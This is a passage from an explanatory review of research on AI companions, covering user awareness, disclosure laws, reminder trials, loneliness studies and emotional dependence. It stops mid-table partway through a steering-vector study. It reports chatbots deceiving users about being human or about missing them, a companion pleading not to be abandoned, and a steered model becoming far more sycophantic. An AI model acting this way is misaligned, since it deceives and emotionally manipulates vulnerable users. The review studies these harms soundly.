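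People may also act as though a chatbot has feelings without believing that it does. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that her companion would suddenly plead with her not to abandon it. Sometimes she pressed the button that replaces a reply with a new one, and then felt bad, as if she had ignored what the companion said. Her guilt may be the kind of automatic social response that Nass and Moon described in people using desktop computers. Researchers have to ask users whether they believe a companion can suffer, because kindness towards it is weak evidence of that belief.

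Calling this belief a loss of awareness is also more contentious than in Wongbandue's case. No human was waiting for him in New York, whereas philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. Some specific claims that chatbots make are false whatever the answer, though, so a user can reject them without settling that question. For example, if an app runs nothing for a user between messages, its companion's claim to have spent the afternoon missing her is false.

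The belief is not always associated with harm. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton University, told Scientific American that in early survey results, users who credited companions with humanlike qualities such as consciousness reported better effects on their social lives. The belief may not have caused the benefit, because people who benefit more from a companion may come to see it as more humanlike.

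### When belief departs from reality

Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants wondered or firmly believed that they could come to share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death. A 26-year-old man regarded his ChatGPT companion as a god and imagined that he would wake up in her arms after he died. A 22-year-old, also attached to ChatGPT, was cycling home in tears one night when he thought he heard something behind him. He wondered whether his companion had come into the real world to look for him, and he pulled over and searched for a long time before riding on.

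There is too little evidence to call these experiences delusions. Chen and Hiniker did not assess the participants clinically, and the younger man later recognised that he had developed a fixation. Ideas about meeting a loved one after death are also common in many religions. The clinical accounts of delusion involving chatbots describe something more serious, in which a conviction takes over a person's life and resists correction. The figure of four cannot be generalised to all AI users because the study had only 16 participants, whom the researchers sought out because of their romances.

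Both men knew that their companions were not human. The 22-year-old wondered whether, after he died, he might "end up in the [AI] world" that he had created. That idea makes sense only if he knew that his companion did not live in this world, so telling him that she was an AI would not have corrected him.

### How good is the evidence that users do not forget?

Several researchers think the usual worry that users forget they are talking to an AI is misplaced. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots already know the chatbots are not human, and that knowing this does not stop them from forming strong attachments. Banks's work and Chen and Hiniker's interviews support her.

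Those studies had little chance of finding anyone who was deceived, because participants had to see themselves as having an AI partner. Banks posted her request on a forum for Soulmate users. Chen and Hiniker advertised in online communities about AI companions and approached people who had spoken publicly about their relationships. Wongbandue would not have volunteered, because he thought he was talking to a woman called Billie.

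General surveys reach more people but have a similar limitation. In *RealityTest*, 63% of British adults said they had once been unsure, but anyone whom a chatbot had fooled completely would have had nothing to report. Companies have better evidence in their own records. They could publish data on how often users ask a persona whether it is real, what it answers, and how often users then try to arrange a meeting. Researchers would learn more about false beliefs from that data than from another set of interviews with people who already know they are talking to an AI.

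Interviews have a different weakness as evidence about immersion. Asking "Do you know that it's an AI?" reminds the person that it is. Someone may answer correctly in an interview even if the thought never occurred to them during hours of chatting the night before. Researchers could interrupt people during their chats to ask what they are thinking about, but this would break the immersion they want to measure. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as how startled a user is when the companion mentions being an AI.

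There is therefore good evidence that adults who seek out an AI companion, or who come to describe a chatbot as their partner, know they are talking to an AI and readily say so. This gives little reason to assume the same of people who meet a flirtatious persona in the same inbox as their friends, as Wongbandue did, or of people with dementia or other cognitive problems. It also doesn't establish that committed users have this in mind while they chat.

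### Does awareness protect people?

There is plenty of evidence that people become attached to AI companions and come to harm while knowing exactly what they are talking to, so keeping them aware may not help them. Mike knew that Anne was an AI and still grieved for her. A 21-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study skipped classes and stopped revising for exams to talk to her companion on Character.AI, and another woman of the same age called hers "an addiction that keeps me coming back", though neither thought a human was replying.

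Knowing that a companion is an AI can be part of the attraction. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he had once confided in his girlfriend, who told a friend, and soon his whole circle knew. He felt safer confiding in ChatGPT because he thought a big company wouldn't care about his secrets. Another participant liked talking about past hurts without worrying that the listener might think badly of her. Campos-Castillo warns that reminding such users that no human is listening could encourage them to confide more and so draw them in further.

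All this shows that awareness is not enough to prevent attachment, but it may still have an effect. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with people who don't know they are talking to an AI, which the interviews lack. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues includes such a comparison, and knowing that the partner was an AI seems to have weakened the bond without preventing it. Trials of reminders test the same question more directly.

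The answer probably also depends on the harm. Wongbandue packed a suitcase because he thought a woman was waiting for him, and if the chatbot had answered his question truthfully, he might well have had no reason to go. The same goes for someone about to send money to an invented lover. But users can lose sleep, neglect friends or take bad advice even when they know they are talking to an AI, because they enjoy the conversation or trust what the chatbot tells them.

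Knowing that a companion is an AI can also give people a reason to leave. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study ended her relationship with a Replika companion partly because it had to look up a film to discuss it with her and had never seen it. The student with the AI professor also stopped talking to him when she began to doubt that his affection was genuine. Within days she missed having someone to tell about a good meal or a funny sight, and she went back to him with her doubts unresolved.

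## Do reminders that the companion is an AI protect users?

New York, California and the European Union now require companies to tell some or all chatbot users that they are talking to an AI. New York also requires companies to repeat the notice every few hours. A reminder could help someone who thinks a person is typing. Researchers disagree about whether it helps the larger group who already know they are talking to an AI, and there is little experimental evidence on either side.

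### What the rules require

The table summarises the clauses in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025); the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243; the newer Californian law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026); and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The start dates for the New York law and SB 243 come from LexBlog.

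| Law | Who must get the notice | When | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | All users, but only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human | No set time | 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | 1 January 2026 |
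| California, SB 1119 | Children | "Periodically during extended interactions" | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone interacting with the AI, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |

An early draft of California's SB 243, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have been as broad as New York's rule, requiring reminders for every user at least every three hours. The final version kept that interval only for minors, and SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, deletes it. SB 1119 sets no separate start date for the deletion, and Californian laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, so California appears to have no rule requiring regular reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

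Some adults will see California's new notices too, because a company that does not determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. New York has also added to its rules for minors. A law taking effect in January 2027 will bar companies from designing chatbots that pretend to be human when talking to children, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

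California's SB 243 does not cover bots that only do customer service, the setting where confusion seems most common. Customer service is where most of the British adults in the *RealityTest* survey remembered being unsure what they were dealing with. The EU rule does cover customer service bots.

### When the AI is obvious

Under the EU AI Act, a company need not tell people that they are talking to an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, warned that this exception could remove the duty to disclose where emotional risks are greatest. For example, a man who has designed his own girlfriend on Character.AI almost certainly knows that she is artificial, so the company might not have to tell him.

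The European Commission has since published guidelines that interpret the exception narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that there must be "almost no doubt left" that the user is dealing with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers may qualify, but a chatbot on a shop's help page does not. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, noted in *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI generated text* that the draft guidelines judged obviousness by the average member of the target audience. By that test, an app that advertises AI girlfriends to adults has a better case for an exemption than a flirtatious persona that messages a retired man on Facebook. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

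California's rule for adults is similar. Someone who installs Replika knowing it is an AI would probably never trigger it. New York has no such exception, so a New Yorker who has talked to the same companion for years still gets a notice every day they use it.

The exception makes sense if the notice is meant to prevent deception, since people who are not deceived don't need it. But if the notice is meant to prevent emotional dependence, the exception leaves out many of the people most likely to become dependent.

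### What lawmakers hope to achieve

The European Commission's stated aims, which mostly concern deception, are to reduce impersonation, manipulation and fraud and to help people make informed decisions. New York's aims are broader. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator behind the law, said it would protect vulnerable users from "the risks of digital companionship". The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use".

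A notice that the companion is an AI could correct a false belief without making the user less attached. A pop-up at two in the morning might get a user to go to bed, whatever its wording. California's current notice for minors combines a reminder that the chatbot is not human with a suggestion to take a break. If teenagers who saw it began to log off earlier, nobody could tell whether the reminder or the suggestion was responsible.

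The three-hour interval also limits what reminders can do. Someone who opens a companion app for twenty minutes, six times a day, may see only the opening notice. New York's clause does not specify how long a user must pause before a conversation is no longer "continuing".

### The case against reminders

The main objection to regular reminders is that they may not reduce attachment and could make some users worse off. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo make this argument in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

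Laestadius's argument starts from evidence that users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius described one of their earlier studies, which drew on Replika users' own accounts and found people in long friendships and romances with a product they fully understood to be an AI. The study supports this part of the argument, but it does not show whether those users would have become more attached if they had not known this.

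In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo argues that users confide in a chatbot more readily because they know there is no person behind it. They expect it won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder meant to weaken the bond might strengthen it.

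There is some evidence for each link in that chain. Frei and Sparzynski cite research in which awareness that a system was artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. But the conclusion about reminders is an inference. A man who chose ChatGPT because it can't gossip learns nothing new from a notice that it is not human. The notice might make him more willing to confide by reminding him of this as he decides whether to share something, or he might close it without reading it. The link between confiding and closeness is also uncertain, since the amount that participants disclosed did not reliably predict closeness in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues.

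The two researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. They cite work on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. That distress was caused by a change in the companion's behavior, which a banner stating a fact users already know does not alter. Reminders could still hurt someone whose only source of support is the chatbot, and nobody yet knows how often they do.

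Their most serious concern is that an isolated user, reminded that the companion does not exist in this world, might consider suicide as a way to join it. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and had expressed such a wish in a final message. She also told Higley about two teenagers who had died and whose notebooks contained a phrase from an online community devoted to "shifting" into alternate realities. She said it was unclear whether that interest had led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress had caused both. These cases justify caution in designing reminders, but they do not show that a reminder can prompt the wish.

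Laestadius would ban ambiguous marketing and prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are. She and Campos-Castillo want research into when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense. Frei and Sparzynski, by contrast, suggest that lawmakers could consider limiting regular reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that other users are not interrupted. Users are probably most absorbed in intimate conversations, so reminders there are the most likely to have an effect but also the most likely to hurt.

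### What experiments can tell us so far

Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was "no clear evidence" that reminders stop people from forming attachments. There is also no clear evidence that reminders deepen attachment or cause lasting distress.

The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues comes closest to testing such reminders. Students who knew their partner was an AI felt somewhat less close to it than students who believed it was human. But Replika users already know they are talking to an AI, so there is little reason to expect a reminder to have the same effect on them. The students also learned what their partner was only once, before they had formed a relationship with it.

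### Who might benefit

A reminder is most useful to someone who wrongly believes they are talking to a human, but it has to reach them in time. Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with Big sis Billie was so short that a reminder set for three hours might never have appeared, and the opening notice soon scrolled out of view. A label that stayed on screen might have helped more, and so might a truthful answer when he asked whether Billie was real. Frei and Sparzynski note that Utah already has a rule like this for mental health chatbots.

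Immersed users know that the companion is an AI but aren't thinking about it, and a notice can bring it back to mind. One ChatGPT user told Chen and Hiniker that this can be unpleasant. How long the effect lasts is unknown, and users might be absorbed again two messages later. A reminder would probably help most just before a decision, such as whether to follow the companion's advice to stop speaking to a relative, but a reminder sent on a timer would arrive at that moment only by chance.

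A user who believes that the companion has feelings can accept the reminder "You are not communicating with a human" without giving up that belief. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know something is not human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. A New York State Assembly bill from March 2025, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have addressed this by adding that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Campos-Castillo attributes those words to New York's law, but the clause now in force does not contain them. Frei and Sparzynski describe a North Carolina proposal that would require companions to disclose that they are not sentient and do not experience love or lust.

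Such wording addresses what the user believes, but it requires companies to state as fact something that philosophers still debate. SB 1119 instead requires companies, from July 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop companions used by children from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion. This may work better than a notice, because a child would no longer see a banner saying the companion has no feelings above a message saying it does.

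Reminders are least useful to someone with a delusion, who already holds the belief despite clear evidence and will probably still hold it after seeing a pop-up. That person needs a clinician. People who are knowingly acting out a story have no false belief to correct, so the notice only interrupts them.

### A trial that would settle the matter

A companion company could run a useful trial with adults who already use its app and agree to take part. For three months, everyone would see a notice at the start of each day, and chance would decide what else they saw:

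- no further notices
- "You are talking to an AI, not a person" every three hours
- the same words every half hour
- "You have been chatting for a while. Would you like a break?" every half hour

Comparing the two half-hourly notices would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interruption. Researchers would measure dependence, loneliness and time spent with other people before and after. With permission, they would use the chat logs to see whether people confided more after a notice, and they would ask users about their mood soon afterwards. In New York, the law would rule out the first option, but the company could still compare half-hourly and three-hourly notices.

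The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. With the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a small effect of 0.2, that is roughly 390 people per group, or about 1,600 in all. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than that for their month-long trial, so the effect of reminders on ordinary attachment is well within reach of researchers.

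Rare harms are much harder to study. If one user in 1,000 would have a suicidal crisis during the trial, and reminders raised this to 1.5 in 1,000, detecting the increase would take about 78,000 people per group. An ethics board would probably also exclude people already in crisis, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most. Laestadius told Kokal that the major chatbot companies hold the relevant data, and that ideally they would share it and commit to publishing the findings, whatever the results.

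Those companies could compare New Yorkers with users in neighbouring states before and after November 2025 without assigning users to groups. However, on the same day that New York's law began requiring reminders, it also began requiring companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. If crises became rarer in New York, the referrals might be the reason, and they could also hide any harm from the reminders.

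## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. In experiments, people feel less lonely straight after talking to a warm chatbot. Trials that compared chatbots with other activities for two weeks or more have not found that this relief lasts, and two of them found that using chatbots left people lonelier. Surveys of people who chose to use an AI companion are harder to interpret, because lonely people are more likely to choose one.

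Most of these studies use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. Researchers often express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. If two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% of the less lonely group score as less lonely than the other group's average.

### Fifteen minutes to a week

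The best-known evidence of relief is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They assigned online workers to one of several 15-minute activities and asked them to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. One activity was chatting with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on an early OpenAI model and was instructed to be creative and very talkative.

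| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 (not statistically significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

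Jessie therefore did about as well as a person, but the person was a stranger doing the same paid task. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest difference. People assigned to do nothing sat alone without any device, which made them lonelier, so almost any activity might have seemed helpful by comparison. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing question, though they got similar results with those people included.

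In a larger experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's manner mattered by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a warm companion and by 2.1 points after a chat with a formal assistant. It did not change reliably after a chat with a bot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard may explain the relief, but the researchers controlled only the chatbot's manner, not how heard people felt, so something else about the warm chatbot could have caused both.

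The team also ran a week-long trial comparing 314 people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day with 362 who only rated their loneliness once a day. During a typical session, loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7, or 0.20 standard deviations. One participant called the chats "a rather pleasant routine".

The benefit showed little sign of building up from day to day. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among people who never talked to Jessie. The researchers suggest that the daily questions themselves may have felt caring. Companion users were reliably less lonely than the others on four of the seven days, but only in ratings taken just after a chat. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, accordingly describes the reductions as "momentary".

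### Two weeks

Many first-year students have left their friends behind and not yet made new ones, so they are a natural group for studying longer-lasting relief. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks. A second group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

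404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer, and by around 2% both among those who talked to a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a journal. Because the journal group improved about as much as the chatbot group, the 2% drop does not show that talking to Sam had a benefit of its own.

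Sam did improve students' mood after a chat, and its messages showed more empathy than the human partners' did. Li suggests that students also needed to give support, which they did much less with Sam than with a peer. The trial also compared a chatbot with a possible new friend on the same campus, who could offer more than texts. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a peer can invite someone to a study group. The student pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and a third of these students later exchanged contact details.

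Most of the students were not severely lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. UBC Psychology reports that the researchers warned against reading the result as evidence of harm, and that Dunn thought companions might still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

In another two-week trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI chatbots with 319 who did not. Loneliness fell by 0.099 standard deviations more among those who gave them up, so about 54% of them would end up less lonely than the average person who kept using chatbots. The group that gave them up also spent more time interacting with people, and in daily reports the gap between the groups widened as the trial went on.

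That effect is small, and the trial covered AI use in general, so it does not isolate the effect of companionship. People who gave up AI also knew they had, so some may have made a point of seeing friends or reported the improvement they expected.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of satisfaction with friendships, family and community.

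The trial had only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could easily have missed a small effect. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, according to the same formula that gave about 390 people per group for an effect of 0.2. The result makes a large change in average loneliness unlikely in either direction, but it is compatible with modest harm or with the modest relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

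After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire for social connection than the word-game players did, but by the third week the difference had disappeared. Participants answered questions about whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now". A high score could mean that Replika had made someone more interested in company, or that it had left them feeling deprived of it.

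Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores were no better. A user may sincerely report that a companion has improved their social life even when a broader questionnaire shows no improvement.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents said they had used Replika since it ended, compared with 62% for the word games. The participants' low interest in Replika is weak evidence about people who already love their companions.

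### A month of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week ChatGPT trial in which people who discussed personal topics came to prefer confiding in AI. Besides assigning topics, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

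The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed, by an estimated 0.04 and 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. It also reported that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

Those comparisons adjusted for how long people chatted, which partly undoes the random assignment. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text, so six minutes a day was typical for the expressive-voice group but high for the text group. The adjustment compares people who chatted for the same amount of time, and those people may have differed from the start.

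A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that no assigned condition, whether voice or topic, had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. This is the result to rely on, so older claims that voice chatbots ease loneliness have lost the main support they had from this trial.

In the first version, people who chatted for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence. Average use ranged from one minute to almost 28 minutes a day. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. Someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT for longer because of it.

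Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, as did time spent socialising. Every participant used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot, the season or something else caused these changes.

A much larger French experiment did include a comparison group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that three researchers working with CESifo, a Munich economics research network, asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

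Because participants were randomly assigned to chat or not, this trial is stronger evidence of harm than any survey of users. But the size of the harm is unclear. Osmonbekov doesn't report it, and a trial with about 6,200 people in each group can detect an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations, which would matter little in most people's lives. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that some conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to call somebody or go out. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues found no overall effect on wellbeing.

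### People who chose a companion

Many users say their companion helps with loneliness. When De Freitas and colleagues analysed 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika, 19.5% mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive. One reviewer of another app, iGirl, wrote, "I just started and I already feel less lonely." These reviews are good evidence that some people feel relief, but not of how common it is, since someone who felt worse may have deleted the app without reviewing it.

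Surveys often find lower wellbeing among people who use chatbots for company. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, and their wellbeing was 0.48 lower than that of other users (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Single people scored lower than everyone else by a similar amount, 0.47, in the same analysis.

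Wellbeing in this study was the average of six questions, only one of which was about loneliness. Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing. The exception was people who mainly wanted companionship. Their wellbeing was further below that of other users if they used the chatbots intensively or were willing to share personal matters.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AI companions make up for a lack of friends. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but among those who did, having few close ties was linked to low wellbeing at least as strongly as among those who didn't. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", a short-term fix that lacks what people need for lasting wellbeing.

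The Stanford survey covers only one point in time. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned using Replika with their posts from the year after. They did the same for comparison groups of similar people. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The Replika users also wrote increasingly about relationships.

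The team also interviewed 18 active users. Some described a companion as a place to open up or to rehearse a difficult conversation with a supervisor. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argues that such effortless support can make human relationships seem more demanding, so that over time people stop reaching out.

### When lonely people choose companions

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that one in five lonely adults starts using an AI companion, as does one in twenty of the others. There are then 40 lonely users and 40 who are not lonely. Half of users are lonely, compared with about 17% of non-users, even though the companions have not yet affected anyone's loneliness.

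Now suppose the companion cures the loneliness of ten users and harms nobody. Of the 80 users, 30 (38%) are still lonely. In a survey taken then, loneliness would be more than twice as common among users as among non-users, and a careless reader would conclude that the companion had harmed its users.

Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but only for differences that researchers have measured. In the Stanford study, the gap in wellbeing was 0.48 in the original model, which adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots but not for their close friends and relatives. The gap was 0.22 in a model that adjusted for friends and relatives but not for intensity of use. The content of the chats also suggests that some users were already in trouble. Among the donated conversations with a high level of self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.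 The researchers say that low wellbeing could lead people to seek companionship and confide more.

A related problem affects the Aalto study, even though it compared people with their own past. Its interviewees often turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. If a man installs Replika the week his girlfriend leaves him, his posts will probably be sadder in the year after he first mentions Replika than in the year before. Someone who wrote similarly the year before but whose relationship survived is a poor match for him. Matching on earlier behaviour cannot remove the effect of an event that happened just as someone began using a companion.

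Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). When people's social use of chatbots rose, they tended to report more emotional isolation at the next survey, about four months later. Folk says in 404 Media's report that isolation also predicted later chatbot use, and that both effects were small.

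The results differed for a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not reliably predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The study offers stronger evidence that loneliness draws people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness once they accounted for factors such as personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use.

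### Compared with what, and for how long?

The trials appear to disagree partly because they asked different questions.

| Trial | Length | What the chatbot was up against | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Lower straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | A stranger online | About the same |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | A daily loneliness rating | Lower straight after chats |
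| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | A one-sentence journal | About the same |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 2 weeks | Giving up AI | Slightly higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Osmonbekov, on the French trial | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |

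Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from when they measured loneliness. A person can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely as before by the next morning. The short experiments measured how people felt right after a conversation, while the longer ones mostly measured something closer to whether the relief lasted, so both sets of findings can be right.

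The comparison also determines whether a trial can detect lost time with other people. In the Replika trial, both groups spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen, so comparing them would not show whether this took time away from friends. The ChatGPT trial could not show this either, because everyone in it used the chatbot. The French trial and the one in which people gave up AI could detect such losses because they compared chatbot use with ordinary life or with life without chatbots. Both found that people who used chatbots spent less time with others.

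This suggests that companions do the most harm when they replace human company, and that their effect depends on what a person would otherwise be doing. A student who lives among potential friends may lose something by spending the evening with a chatbot. A housebound widow with nobody to call may well benefit, because her situation is closer to that of the people who sat and did nothing for 15 minutes. None of these trials focused on people like her.

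In a New York pilot programme, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. But Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group, and people who join a programme when they are at their loneliest often improve without it. A fair test would also compare the chatbot with human contact. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by telephoning them for about ten minutes, two to five times a week.

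## How does emotional dependence on a companion develop, and how common is it?

People can find a companion hard to give up even when its comfort wears off by the next morning. In a month-long British trial, almost a quarter of participants grew sadder about their conversations ending while enjoying them less. This may be an early sign that reliance is becoming compulsive and turning into emotional dependence. Nobody has good figures for how many users become emotionally dependent. Published rates of possible warning signs range from 0.15% to 63%, mostly because researchers counted very different things.

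### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave the twentieth cigarette of the day and barely enjoy it. Researchers who study drugs and gambling use this distinction to explain why people pursue things that no longer give them much pleasure.

Suppose a man talks to an AI companion for half an hour every evening. In March he looks forward to it because the conversations make him laugh. By June he finds them repetitive, but he feels uneasy if he misses one. He has moved from reliance towards dependence, though a usage log would show the same half hour each evening.

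Fading enjoyment is not a problem in itself. The early excitement of a good marriage also fades, even as the couple may grow more attached, but both people keep benefiting. Researchers therefore need to measure liking, wanting and wellbeing separately, and more than once, to tell whether attachment to a chatbot is healthy.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured all three. They also controlled how strongly a chatbot invited a bond by changing the numbers inside the model. They chose this over written instructions to be warm or distant because users can override such instructions by asking the chatbot to "act more like a tool".

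A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and looked for a pattern in its activations that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour. They used thousands of pairs of replies, one inviting a bond and the other avoiding it. A training program adjusted a list of numbers, the steering vector, until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. In the trial, the model's activations at one layer became

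h′ = h + λv

where h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. If a user mentions a bad day at work, the model at λ = 1 might reply that it has had days like that too and wants to hear everything. At λ = −1 it might list three ways to resolve a workplace dispute.

In simulated conversations, requests to change style moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions. A preliminary study of 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences between settings and that the replies stayed coherent. However, the vector also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some effects the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come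 from flattery.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

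### What changed over four weeks

The table compares people whose chatbots had positive settings with those whose chatbots had negative ones. Most measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
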